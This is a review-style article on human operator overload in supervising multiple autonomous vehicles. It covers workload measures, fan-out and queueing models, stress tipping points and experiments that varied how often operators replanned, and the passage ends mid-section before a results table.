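# Operator overload in the supervision of several autonomous vehicles: when more intervention lowers team performance

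## What it means for one person to supervise several autonomous vehicles

Drones, robotic boats and driverless taxis can steer themselves, but most still work under a person who sets their goals, watches them and steps in when something goes wrong. One person can supervise several vehicles. Managers would like each operator to supervise more because, as Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues note in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016), fewer operators mean less training and lower staff costs. Human attention limits how many vehicles one person can handle. An operator is overloaded when the work demands more attention than they have, and their decisions then come late, get worse or no longer make much difference. Some researchers suspect that overload can make itself worse. When vehicles do badly, the operator is tempted to step in more often, which adds work. Past some point,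 the extra work spoils the operator's decisions, and the vehicles do even worse.

*Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) describes a simulated 20-minute mission in which one operator supervises four vehicles. A fixed-wing drone, a helicopter-like drone and a boat search an area for hidden targets, and an armed aircraft attacks the hostile ones once the operator approves. Software called an automated scheduler directs the vehicles from moment to moment, assigning tasks and proposing new plans. Suppose that after ten minutes a dark overlay still marks most of the map as unsearched, and the search vehicles keep circling close to ground they have already covered. The operator could mark a distant corner for the team to search or ask the scheduler for a whole new plan. Either might speed up the search, but the operator has to decide whether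 to spend time on it while a newly found target waits to be identified and a message from command sits unread.

### Supervising instead of steering

Engineers call this operator's job supervisory control: automation runs the vehicles, and a person sets goals, monitors and occasionally steps in. In *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations*, a review for Australia's Department of Defence, Wang and Kosowski (2019) contrast it with remote control and teleoperation, in which a person steers the vehicle continuously (in teleoperation, with the help of video or other sensor signals). Full autonomy is the other extreme, where nobody needs to intervene. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's work into six duties: planning, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. Intervening is probably a small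 part of the work when the vehicles are running well.

How many vehicles one person can manage depends heavily on the level at which that person works. Porat and colleagues divide the work into three nested layers. The innermost keeps the aircraft in stable flight, the middle one covers navigation (routes, timing and avoiding threats), and the outermost is the mission itself, where someone has to decide what is worth looking at. Flying an aircraft by hand takes so much attention that one person can run several only if automation handles flight and routine navigation. Even then, the number depends on the job. In their studies with experienced drone operators, one person could supervise up to 15 aircraft by monitoring their health and status, but could control only three when the work included managing the mission and the payload.

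Clare's simulation limits the operator to the mission layer. The operator cannot steer a vehicle or assign a job to a particular one, and cannot hand the whole mission over to the software.

### Chosen and prompted work

An intervention is any operator action that changes what the vehicles would otherwise do. Clare's operators could intervene in four ways. They could create a search task, which is an instruction to search a chosen place. They could replan, which means asking the scheduler for a new plan, judging it, and accepting or rejecting it. They could change the scheduler's formula for scoring plans so that its priorities matched the mission's current goals. They could also try a "what-if" assignment, forcing a single task into the plan to see how the rest would change.

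The operator decides when to do any of these. Other tasks arrive at times the operator doesn't choose, such as identifying a target in a pop-up window, authorizing the armed aircraft to fire, or replying to a chat message. The distinction isn't always clear in practice. In Clare's simulation, the replan button flashed green and a sound played whenever the scheduler had a plan that scored at least 5% better than the current one, but the operator could ignore this prompt or press the button without it.

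Designers have considerable control over the prompted load. Under what Wang and Kosowski call management by consent, a vehicle waits until the operator approves its decision, which can overwhelm the operator with approval requests. Under management by exception, the vehicle goes ahead unless the operator objects within a set time. This is less work for the operator, but it makes it easy to trust the automation too much and stop checking.

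Prompted work takes up part of the operator's time before the operator has chosen to do anything. Clare analysed 60 missions by 30 people and found that prompted work took roughly 30% of their time at the start, then declined more or less steadily as fewer new targets and messages came in. A worried operator can do more chosen work, so if overload leads to further overload, it has to do so mainly through that work.

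### Workload and its measures

Workload is the demand that tasks place on the operator's limited mental resources. Other definitions are in use, and *Human Mental Workload*, a survey of the research by Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), found none that everybody accepts. The number of vehicles alone does not measure workload. Five of Porat's operators each monitored five aircraft by comparing numbers on a screen with a paper checklist, which took about five minutes per aircraft. Once the screen showed all the aircraft together and flagged abnormal values, the time fell to two minutes, and it stayed there when the number of aircraft doubled to ten.

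Many models of operators rely on utilization, a simple ratio:

utilization = time the operator is busy with tasks ÷ total mission time

An operator who is busy for 12 minutes of a 20-minute mission has a utilization of 60%. Software can log utilization throughout a mission without interrupting the operator. According to earlier research, trouble begins at about 70%. In Clare's 60 missions, utilization fell from around 60% to around 30% by the end.

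Clare calls two assumptions behind utilization "dubious": that every busy minute is equally demanding, and that monitoring adds no workload. An operator who stares at the map for three minutes, trying to work out why the boat has turned round, counts as idle. Monitoring is a large part of supervisory control, so utilization leaves out much of the job. Clare uses it anyway because earlier studies had found it useful, especially for following changes over time. That seems a fair defence when comparing one minute of a mission with another, but it is weaker when comparing two systems, because one may need far more monitoring than the other.

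Researchers can also ask operators to rate their own workload, using a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six ratings. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of scales for human-robot interaction research, explains that the ratings of mental, physical and time demands describe the demands of the task, while those of effort, frustration and performance describe how the person responds to it. Such ratings can capture the strain of watching, which utilization misses. But the usual scoring merges all six into one number, so a rushed operator and a frustrated one can get the same score. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) summarises a warning from Kosch and colleagues that a single number may obscure which factor caused the load.

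Scores from different laboratories are also hard to compare. The 2024 review *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* covers 19 articles that used a standard battery of cockpit-like computer tasks. The mean score was 25.3 for easy versions and 62.8 for hard ones, but scores ranged from 10 to 56 for the easy versions and from 45 to 77 for the hard ones, so a score of 50 could come from either. A questionnaire at the end of a mission gives one score for the whole mission, so it can miss an operator becoming overloaded and recovering within minutes. Asking during the mission gives the operator another task.

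Physiological signs, such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity, can be measured continuously without asking the operator questions, but they respond to more than workload. Longo and colleagues point out that the time of day and stimulants affect arousal, the body's general alertness, and that people's bodies react differently to real and simulated tasks. A change in heart rate might therefore come from many alerts or from strong coffee. Researchers more often use one or two kinds of measure than combine questionnaires, task performance and physiology, so the meaning of "high workload" in a study depends on what the experimenters recorded.

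### The inverted-U, and why it is only a rough guide

Discussions of workload and performance often start from a curve shaped like an upside-down U, usually called the Yerkes-Dodson law. People with too little to do get bored and miss things, people with a moderate load do best, and people with too much begin to fail.

Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, studied learning in mice, not human workload. They trained forty mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one, gave a shock for each wrong choice, and counted how many trials a mouse needed before it stopped making mistakes. When the boxes were moderately hard to tell apart, mice learned fastest with a medium shock (300 in the experimenters' units), which Yerkes and Dodson had not expected. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, the strongest shock (420) worked best, with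 no clear slowing of learning as the shocks got stronger. When the boxes looked much alike, a fairly weak shock (195) worked best. Each of these results rests on only two or four mice per shock strength.

In the original finding, the best strength depended on the difficulty of the task, and the easy task produced no inverted-U. The 2025 review *A review of music performance anxiety in the lens of stress models* traces the familiar single curve to influential 1950s work on emotion and learning, which left out task difficulty. Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, regard the law as over-simplistic and only tangentially related to how people perform under stress. Corbett (2015), in *From law to folklore*, finds no empirical basis for using it as a guide to stress at work.

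Some studies do find the curve. In the 2024 study *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, mice were most likely to be performing well at moderate levels of arousal, as judged from their pupils and movements. Clare cites Miller's 1978 survey of many studies of people processing information. As information came in faster, people gave more correct responses up to a point, and then fewer. The survey is better evidence about operators than experiments with shocks are, because processing information is closer to what operators do.

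The 2026 review *Informational stress in cognitive systems* treats the curve as a qualitative guideline rather than a quantitative rule, which seems about right. Enough work will presumably overwhelm anybody, but where performance peaks depends on the task and the person. Longo and colleagues report that simple tasks go best at high arousal and complex ones at lower arousal, and that skilled people reach their peak at greater task complexity than unskilled people do. To find out where a particular operator starts to fail, a designer will have to measure it on the system in question.

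### From a curve to a loop

The inverted-U curve relates workload to performance at one moment. The idea that overload causes more overload depends on what the operator does next, which the curve does not describe.

A balancing loop is a circle of causes that counteracts any change entering it. For example, when a room cools, a thermostat turns the heating on, and once the room warms up, it turns the heating off again. A reinforcing loop enlarges any change entering it. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint sound, the loudspeaker plays it back louder, and the microphone picks it up again, until the sound becomes a howl.

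The loop that Clare proposes for operators runs as follows:

poor performance → less trust → more intervention → overload → poorer performance

Trust here means the operator's belief that the automation will help achieve the goal. Wang and Kosowski distinguish balancing loops from reinforcing loops by counting negative links. A link is positive if the two variables it connects change in the same direction and negative if they change in opposite directions. A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of negative links and reinforcing if it has an even number.

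Trust rises and falls with performance, so that link is positive. Operators intervene more when their trust falls, so that link is negative. If the operator has attention to spare and the extra interventions improve performance, the last link is positive. The loop then has one negative link, which makes it balancing, so when a slow search prompts the operator to help, the search recovers. For an operator near the limit, more intervention raises workload (positive), and higher workload lowers performance (negative). The loop then has two negative links, which makes it reinforcing. The same response to a slow search may therefore help or harm the mission, depending on how much attention the operator has left. Clare, who built both loops into a simulation called CHAS, suggests that there may be a tipping point beyond which the reinforcing loop dominates and the system no longer recovers by itself.

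Each step in the chain is a separate claim that could be false. An operator may not notice that the search has slowed down, or may notice and still trust the scheduler. The step from overload back to more intervention looks especially doubtful, because Clare himself cites research in which people's typical first response to extreme stress is to freeze. An operator who freezes intervenes less, which would stop the loop but do little to help the mission.

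### Three findings and two baselines

The same system can provide evidence that more intervention helps, that it stops helping and that it does harm. Suppose the scheduler alone would get 50% of the map searched, an operator who steps in occasionally raises that to 60%, and one who steps in at a moderate rate raises it to 70%. Over that range, more intervention helps. If an even busier operator also reaches 70%, more intervention has stopped helping. The operator has wasted some effort, but the search is no worse. If the busier operator reaches only 62%, more intervention does harm.

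When the operator intervenes too often, team performance is 62%, which is lower than the 70% achieved at a moderate rate but well above the 50% the scheduler would manage alone. Human value added, which is team performance with the operator minus what the automation would achieve by itself, has therefore shrunk from 20 points to 12. This is a reason for the operator to step in less often, but leaving the vehicles alone would be justified only if performance fell below 50%. Writers who say that overload "lowers performance" often mean compared with the moderate rate, but readers can easily think they mean that the team would do better without the operator.

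The no-operator baseline, meaning what the automation would achieve alone, is also hard to obtain for some measures. In Clare's mission, only a person may identify targets or approve an attack, so the baseline makes sense for the area searched but not for the number of hostile targets destroyed.

The loop requires both that intervention lowers performance and that lower performance leads the operator to intervene more, so even solid evidence of the first would not establish it. Records of past missions cannot by themselves show that intervention lowers performance. A search that goes badly for an unrelated reason, such as bad weather, will attract interventions, so the records could show many interventions alongside poor results even if every intervention helped. To separate cause from effect, an experimenter has to vary how often operators intervene, or at least how often the system prompts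 them to, and measure the team's performance.

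## How an operator runs out of capacity: workload limits and backlogs

Operators tend to get into trouble well before they are busy all the time, and researchers often put the limit at about 70% utilization. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had people supervise simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites this experiment and two other works for the finding that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. It also lists the experiment among three simulation studies in which one person controlled one to 12 aircraft under various levels of automation.

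The figure is older than the missile experiment. Later papers trace it to Schmidt's 1978 analysis of air traffic controllers' workload and to work by Rouse in 1983. Schmidt treated the controller as the server in a queue, like a cashier with a line of customers, and this picture shows why a limit might lie well below 100%. Tasks arrive unevenly, so some of them turn up while the operator is busy with another. In the simplest textbook queue, where both the gaps between tasks and the lengths of tasks are random,

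average wait before a task starts = average task length × utilization ÷ (1 − utilization)

If tasks take 30 seconds on average, a new task waits 30 seconds when the operator is busy 50% of the time, 70 seconds at 70%, and 270 seconds at 90%.

In this formula, waits grow faster and faster, with no sudden change at 70%. The longest acceptable wait depends on the job. A drone about to enter a missile's range can't wait 70 seconds, while one that has finished photographing a field can wait much longer. The 70% figure is therefore best treated as a warning level. It gives a designer a reason to start testing, but I would be surprised if two quite different systems failed at the same point.

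### Fan-out: how many vehicles fit

A manager is more likely to ask how many vehicles one person can handle than how busy that person will be. Olsen and Wood proposed a simple formula for this in 2003. It needs two quantities, which Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, define as averages. Neglect time measures a vehicle's neglect tolerance: it is how long the vehicle can be expected to perform acceptably with no attention from the operator. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on the vehicle to bring it back to an acceptable level. The number of vehicles one person can control, called fan-out, is

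fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each drone runs well for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. While the first drone is running by itself, the operator has time to attend to six others, so the fan-out is 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7.

Seven drones at 10 seconds each fill the whole 70-second cycle, so an operator at the fan-out limit has a utilization of 100%. The other rule of thumb, which keeps utilization under 70%, allows the same operator only four drones (57%), since a fifth would bring utilization to 71%.

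The formula is optimistic because it assumes behavior that real operators do not reliably show. As *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) explains, it assumes that vehicles need help one at a time and get it immediately, and that the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs attention and always turns to the right vehicle.

### Three kinds of waiting

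Cummings and Mitchell correct the formula by adding the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator. A vehicle waits during the interaction itself, while the operator works out what is wrong and what to do about it. It waits in a queue if the operator is busy with another vehicle. And it waits when the operator has lost track of the situation and hasn't noticed that it needs help. The wait during interaction is already part of interaction time, so only the other two are new:

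fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queue wait + wait from lost awareness) + 1

If each of the same drones spends an average of 5 seconds in the queue and 15 seconds unnoticed, fan-out falls from 7 to 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3. Cummings and Mitchell present even the corrected number as an upper limit, not a forecast of what a given person will manage.

In an experiment to measure these waits, 12 people, most of them with pilot training, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones followed a prepared plan, which the operator changed when something unexpected happened. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13. Waits averaged 82 seconds during interaction, 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds from lost awareness. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session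 and 72% in the harder one. Typically, an operator had forgotten to fire at a target, leaving a drone circling needlessly, or had let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to turn it away.

The experimenters inferred awareness from mouse clicks and time stamps, counting it as lost whenever a drone had a problem and the operator was not acting on that problem or anything else. An operator who had seen the problem and was silently thinking it over would presumably count as unaware, so the 264 seconds attributed to lost awareness may be somewhat too high. It is still much longer than the delay from queueing. If the result holds more generally, a model that contains only queues will miss most of the delay.

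The experiment also compared four versions of the display operators used to manage the schedule. The simplest was a table of times, and another showed the same information as a timeline. A third added advice to the timeline, highlighting coming periods when several drones would need the operator at once and recommending schedule changes to relieve them. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Including waiting times in the calculation lowered the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the version. The 36% reduction was for the most automated version, even though queues should hardly have mattered there.

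The version that gave advice did surprisingly badly. In the harder session, its users left drones waiting in the queue for significantly longer than users of the most automated version did. Cummings and Mitchell found that when these operators had nothing specific to do, they fixated on the predicted busy periods and kept asking to change the times at which drones were due at their targets, and blamed the delays on this habit. Each change the computer recommended solved one conflict but sometimes created another. Meanwhile the operators lost track of the drones, and several large queues formed late in the session, when they had to do difficult replanning. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators were saturated and were not effectively controlling their four drones.

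This is close to the loop that Clare proposed. The operators intervened to prevent trouble they saw coming, and the interventions used up the attention they were trying to save. But only three people used each version of the display, and the experimenters varied the display, not the number of interventions. Cummings and Mitchell warn that having so few subjects limits how far the results generalize. The case shows how operators could become overloaded by work they chose to take on, but it is too small to establish how often that happens.

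A larger study tested capacity more directly by varying the number of vehicles in the team. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) describes a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which operators sent vehicles into a maze to collect objects. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles still in the maze when time ran out. Some of the 64 participants used a basic display that alerted them to a vehicle's needs but did not suggest which vehicle to help first. These participants collected the most objects with about six vehicles, but they left more vehicles in the maze as team size increased. Their scores were highest with four to six vehicles and appeared to fall with eight.

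Crandall and Cummings point out that performance need not have fallen between six and eight vehicles. An operator with eight could have left two parked outside the maze and done as well as with six. Some did, but on average operators sent more than six into the maze in the first minute. Performance therefore fell partly because operators failed to recognise their own limits, and no formula for fan-out accounts for this failure. Crandall and colleagues add that averages such as neglect time and interaction time are too coarse to predict much of the vehicles' behaviour. Their own model replaces each average with a random process estimated from records of real sessions.

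### The operator as a server

Fan-out gives one number for a whole mission. Nehme and Cummings built a discrete-event simulation to follow an operator's workload from minute to minute. This kind of program jumps from one event to the next, and here it tracks which vehicles are waiting for the operator. The operator is a server who handles one vehicle at a time. Each vehicle runs by itself for a period of neglect, then joins the queue, and starts a new period of neglect once the operator has dealt with it.

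How long the operator leaves a vehicle alone depends on two things besides the vehicle:

actual time left alone = neglect time × (level of neglect + (utilization − 0.5)²)

The level of neglect represents the operator's style. A level of 1 means the operator plans to visit each vehicle just when it needs attention, and 0.5 means planning to visit twice as often as necessary, which Nehme and Cummings call micromanagement. The squared term is the penalty for lost awareness. It is zero when the operator is busy exactly half the time and grows as utilization rises or falls from there, because both overworked and bored operators miss things. For a drone with a neglect time of 60 seconds, an operator at 70% utilization notices that it needs attention about 2 seconds late, and an operator at 90% or 10% notices about 10 seconds late.

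The same penalty lowers the quality of the operator's work. Lateness also adds to the workload, since a vehicle left too long takes longer to put right. The model thus contains a small reinforcing loop, in which a busy operator reaches vehicles late, needs longer for each one and gets busier still. The backlog can't grow indefinitely, because a vehicle that is already waiting does not send another request. With three vehicles, the queue never holds more than three requests.

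Nehme and Cummings ran 30 simulated missions for each of 21 combinations of team, operator style and order of service. Every team had three vehicles, and interactions averaged 10 seconds. As the operator moved from visiting vehicles on time to micromanaging them, utilization rose in every team and performance fell in nearly all cases. The exception was a team in which one drone only relayed communications and could be left alone for two minutes. That team's operator had enough spare time that a moderate number of extra visits did not significantly harm performance.

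This result is weak evidence that too much intervention lowers team performance, because that harm is mostly an assumption of the model. The formula for performance gives no credit for visiting a vehicle before it needs a visit. An early visit can help only by leaving a margin against delays. Otherwise it just makes the operator busier, which the formula penalises. Given that assumption, the simulation estimates how the harm varies with the mix of vehicles.

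Nehme and Cummings also assumed the shape of the penalty, a parabola based on the Yerkes-Dodson law, and said that they still had to compare it with experimental data. The law's weaknesses as a guide to human work are well known. Nehme, Mekdeci and colleagues (2008) later used an experiment to validate the model in *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems*. The penalty's minimum at 50% is compatible with a limit of 70% because performance in the model declines only slightly between the two, and the penalty at 70% is less than a sixth of its greatest value. Clare's CHAS model has its own overload curve.

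### Why holding tasks back can raise output

An operator who has just had a hard half-hour will probably work differently from one who has just had a quiet one, even if both now face the same task. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, built this into a queue by giving the operator a state, x, that records how busy they have recently been. It lies between 0 and 1 and changes according to

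dx/dt = (b − x) ÷ τ

Here b is 1 while the operator is working and 0 while they are idle, and τ sets how long past work and rest affect x. If τ is 10 minutes and x starts at 0.5, ten minutes of unbroken work raise x to about 0.82, and ten minutes of rest lower it to about 0.18.

A task that starts when the state is x takes time S(x). Savla and Frazzoli assume that S is U-shaped, so operators are slow after being idle, fastest somewhere in the middle, and slow again after working without a break. They report finding this shape in an earlier experiment with people.

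How many tasks an hour can such an operator sustain? Savla and Frazzoli consider a steady rhythm in which the operator does one task, rests until x is back where it started, and then begins the next. Rearranging their equation gives the length of one such cycle:

cycle length = τ × ln(1 + (e^(S(x)/τ) − 1) ÷ x)

The value of x that gives the shortest cycle gives the largest rate. At any higher rate, the backlog provably grows without limit, whatever the timing of the tasks. When tasks are short compared with τ, the formula simplifies to a rate of about x ÷ S(x), the share of time spent working divided by the time each task takes.

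In the simplified version, an operator who rests between tasks can finish more of them. Suppose a task takes 100 seconds for an operator who never stops, and 60 seconds for one who is busy 70% of the time. The first operator finishes 36 tasks an hour. The second rests for about 25 seconds after each task, which is less than the 40 seconds saved by working faster, and finishes 42 an hour.

Savla and Frazzoli turn this into a rule for software that controls when tasks reach the operator. The software releases the next task only when x is at or below a threshold. Otherwise the task waits, even if the operator is free. The software never drops or interrupts a task. They prove that with the right threshold, this rule keeps the backlog bounded at every arrival rate up to the maximum.

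Suppose that tasks arrive at 40 an hour. An operator who starts fresh and takes each task as it comes may keep up for a long time. But if a large enough backlog builds up, the operator works through it without a break, x rises towards 1, and output falls to 36 an hour. The backlog then grows by about four tasks an hour, even though tasks still arrive at the same rate. With the threshold rule, the same operator would finish 42 an hour and slowly catch up. Working without a break makes the backlog worse here, and I suspect that many supervisors would respond by telling the operator to hurry.

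All this depends on operators slowing down steeply enough when they work without stopping. If S rises only a little near x = 1, the best policy is to keep working. In *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*, Frazzoli and Savla (2012) offer what they call preliminary empirical evidence that the approach suits human operators. They also show that the largest sustainable rate is higher when tasks vary randomly in size than when they all bring the same amount of work.

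Later models are less restrictive. The survey *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) notes that Savla and Frazzoli's model fixes the length of a task when it starts, so an operator cannot tire partway through. The survey's own model lets the operator's speed change during the task. *Stabilizing a Queue Subject to Action-Dependent Server Performance* (2019) finds that a threshold rule is still optimal without the assumption that speed has a single peak. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) lets task time depend on both the operator's state and the level of fidelity chosen for the task. These results are mathematical and do not establish how steeply any particular operator slows down.

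Holding tasks back can also cause long waits, because a bounded backlog can still be long. Savla and Frazzoli left average waiting time for future work. In a 20-minute mission, the time a drone spends circling while the software lets the operator rest may outweigh the gain in output. The rule seems better suited to long shifts with many routine tasks.

### How a short surge becomes a lasting collapse

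*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002), a study of how organisations collapse, attributes the slowdown to work still waiting to be done, rather than to past work as in Savla and Frazzoli's queue. The study began with two disasters in which many small problems arrived close together, none of them beyond the crews' training. One was the collision of two airliners on the runway at Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people. The other was the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 by the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew was also fighting gunboats, dealing with a jammed gun and hearing overlapping messages in their headphones.

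The model has one main quantity, the stock of pending interruptions. New interruptions add to it, and people reduce it by resolving them correctly. An interruption that somebody handles wrongly stays in the stock. Interruptions count by the number of mental steps they need, so an aircraft with engine failure counts for much more than a routine call. The model then works out how much pressure the stock creates:

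stress = (pending interruptions ÷ time in which people want to clear them) ÷ normal rate of resolving them

In the simulations, people normally resolve 10 interruptions a minute. If 15 are pending and they want to clear them within one minute, they need to work at 1.5 times their normal rate, which corresponds to a stress of 1.5.

A growing backlog puts people under stress, which at first makes them work faster, so the backlog shrinks again. This is a balancing loop. Beyond a certain level, stress makes people slower and more prone to error. They lose track of what is pending, attend to the wrong problem and fail to recall things they know. They then clear the backlog more slowly, so it grows further and adds to their stress, which makes the loop reinforcing.

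Rudolph and Repenning tested the model by raising the flow of interruptions for one minute. When the flow doubled, the stock of pending interruptions jumped, people sped up, and the system soon returned to normal. When the flow rose by 120% instead of 100%, people sped up at first, but the stock kept growing and the rate at which they resolved interruptions began to fall. It dropped below the rate of new arrivals, and the system collapsed, even though the surge had ended long before.

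This happens because the curve of output against stress crosses the rate of arrivals twice. At the lower crossing, people keep up comfortably and recover from small disturbances. At the higher crossing, they still resolve interruptions as fast as new ones arrive, but any further stress slows them down and they fall behind. This higher crossing is the tipping point. Although people recover fully from a surge that stops just short of it, a slightly larger surge causes a collapse because they can no longer handle even the normal flow of work.

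The distance between the two crossings is the system's margin of safety. It shrinks as the ordinary load rises and disappears at the greatest load that people can sustain. A manager who adds vehicles until operators are fully productive has therefore left them no margin for a brief surge in interruptions. The risk also depends on how much the load varies around its average. Two simulations both averaged 10 interruptions a minute and differed only in their random variation, which was twice as large in the second. The first run survived, while the second went well for more than 50 minutes and then collapsed within a few minutes. Even with the least variation that Rudolph and Repenning tried, survival times over 1,000 runs ranged from 78 to 15,000 minutes.

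Experience is therefore a poor guide, because up to the tipping point a little more effort always works and people learn that they can cope. Stopping to rethink the situation is good advice when a problem is new, but the backlog keeps growing in the meantime, and the pause can itself push people past the tipping point. An operator who pauses in a crisis to judge a whole new plan takes the same risk. Removing work can help. Rudolph and Repenning discuss a night on an aircraft carrier when several aircraft with mechanical problems were waiting to land. The carrier's crew sent one to an airfield ashore. It ran out of fuel and its crew ejected, but the others landed safely, and Rudolph and Repenning think the decision may have prevented something worse.

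For a vehicle operator to have a tipping point, stress must slow them to below the rate at which work arrives, and the work must wait until they can do it. Rudolph and Repenning argue that a tipping point exists as long as mounting stress eventually lowers performance, but an operator who slows from 10 tasks a minute to seven will still recover if only five are coming in. A stopped robotaxi goes on needing help, which is how a backlog could build up during the 2025 San Francisco blackout. In a search mission, however, the task disappears when the target leaves the search area. Where tasks expire like this, an overloaded operator misses opportunities and may then recover without doing anything.

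The evidence for the model is also indirect. Rudolph and Repenning based the model on case studies and stress research, and did not test it on people. They acknowledge that critics dispute the inverted-U curve, but defend it for urgent tasks that people must finish within minutes or a few hours. Even if they are right, the curve does not show where a real control room's tipping point lies, and the gap between a surge of 100% and one of 120% comes from the simulation's settings.

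### The missing decision to intervene

None of these models includes an operator who sees a search going badly and decides to do more. Fan-out takes the vehicles' needs as given, Savla and Frazzoli's tasks arrive at a fixed rate, and Rudolph and Repenning define an interruption as something that comes from outside. Nehme and Cummings let the operator choose to visit vehicles too often, but they set the level of neglect before a run and keep it fixed however the mission goes.

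Clare's loop depends on that decision to turn poor results into new work. Without it, overload can still reinforce itself through slower work and a growing backlog. Adding it could bring the tipping point closer. The operator who can finish at most 42 tasks an hour might receive 32 as prompts and choose to make another six interventions. If poor results lead the operator to choose 12 instead, the total rises from 38 to 44, and the backlog starts to grow even though the number of prompts has not risen.

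Extra interventions could also reduce the operator's load. An operator can drop chosen work at any moment, so the time spent on those six tasks can be freed when needed, unlike time spent on prompted work. A good intervention may also save work later, for example by giving a drone a route on which it won't need help for ten minutes. An extra intervention adds to the load in the end only if it takes more of the operator's time than it saves. This balance may well change during a mission, since a hurried decision is less likely to save any time.

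Some evidence suggests that people do react this way. In Crandall and Cummings's maze, operators with eight vehicles suddenly rerouted many more of them in the eighth and last minute than operators with six did. They had sent in too many, realised it late, and tried to get them out. They often acted too late and lost vehicles, but they had made the mistake before the burst of interventions, so the interventions may have saved some vehicles and need not have caused any of the losses.

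## Experiments that varied how often operators replanned

Replanning is the easiest operator intervention for an experimenter to speed up or slow down, because software can prompt for it at any interval. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) varied the interval between prompts in several experiments. They used the same simulation as Clare's missions, the Onboard Planning System for Unmanned Vehicles Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance (OPS-USERS). Later papers cite the results as evidence that rapid replanning lowers performance. Some measures support this, but overload is only one possible explanation, and for some of the data it is not the most likely one.

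### How the operator and the vehicles divide the work

*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the system. After the operator approves a list of tasks, such as searching an area or tracking a target, the vehicles divide them up by auction. Each vehicle bids for a task according to how much the task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder gets it. The auction takes less than a second for four vehicles and ten tasks. The vehicles can later swap tasks among themselves without the operator's approval.

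In these missions, the search vehicles look for new targets when they are not doing other tasks. A searching vehicle uses a map of how likely each patch of ground is to hide an undiscovered target, and takes the path most likely to reveal one. It looks only four waypoints ahead, because the computation grows exponentially with path length. It therefore tends to search nearby ground and neglect promising areas farther away, so an operator's search tasks can help. Because targets move, a vehicle may also have good reason to search the same ground again, but this adds nothing to the area covered. A team can therefore do well at finding targets but only moderately well at covering the map, or the reverse.

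The vehicles refuel without help and follow the targets they have found. Only the operator approves attacks and identifies targets. Identifying a target means classifying it as hostile, friendly or unknown and giving it a priority.

Pressing the replan button opens a screen with three shapes: grey for the current plan, green for the scheduler's proposal and blue for a working version that starts as a copy of the proposal. In each shape, a grid fills in to show the area the plan would search, and bars show the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks it includes. More colour generally means a better plan. To try a what-if assignment, the operator drags a missing task into a triangle on the screen, and the scheduler recalculates. The task pops back out if no vehicle has the time or fuel for it. The operator then accepts the working version or cancels and keeps the old plan.

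In the first experiment, operators had a single display, so the replanning screen replaced the map. Each replan therefore took time and hid the vehicles from view.

### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) reports an experiment in which 31 people each took part in three 10-minute missions, in varying order. The software prompted them to replan every 30 seconds in one mission, every 45 seconds in another and every 120 seconds in the third. The scheduler could usually find a better plan about every 10 seconds, but the experimenters held new plans back until the next prompt was due.

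The paper concludes that rapid replanning can cause high workload, which in turn leads to poorer performance. It attributes this particularly to operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly when they chose, which increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. The paper's abstract and the team's later summaries give the direction of these effects but not their size.

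Only nine of the 31 operators consistently replanned when prompted. The other 22 followed some of the prompts or hardly any, and operators generally could not wait the full 120 seconds. Operators therefore did not necessarily replan less often when the prompts were less frequent.

Some of the frequent replanners had lost patience with the scheduler. Clare (2010) reports in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that about 35% of the participants were frustrated by it. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". This resembles the first half of Clare's loop, in which distrust leads to more intervention. But the operators who followed the prompts differed from the rest in other ways. They played more video games than average, and the paper associates poor performance with negative attitudes towards drones. The frequent replanners might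 have done worse however often they replanned.

### Which measures fell

Cummings and colleagues compared the nine operators who followed the prompts, measure by measure, with an "obedient" operator. The nine changed about 30% of the scheduler's plans. The obedient operator was a single person who replanned at every prompt, accepted every plan unchanged and never created a search task, so that person's 27 missions show roughly what the automation would achieve without human guidance.

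The p-values in the table give the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the prompt rate had no effect.

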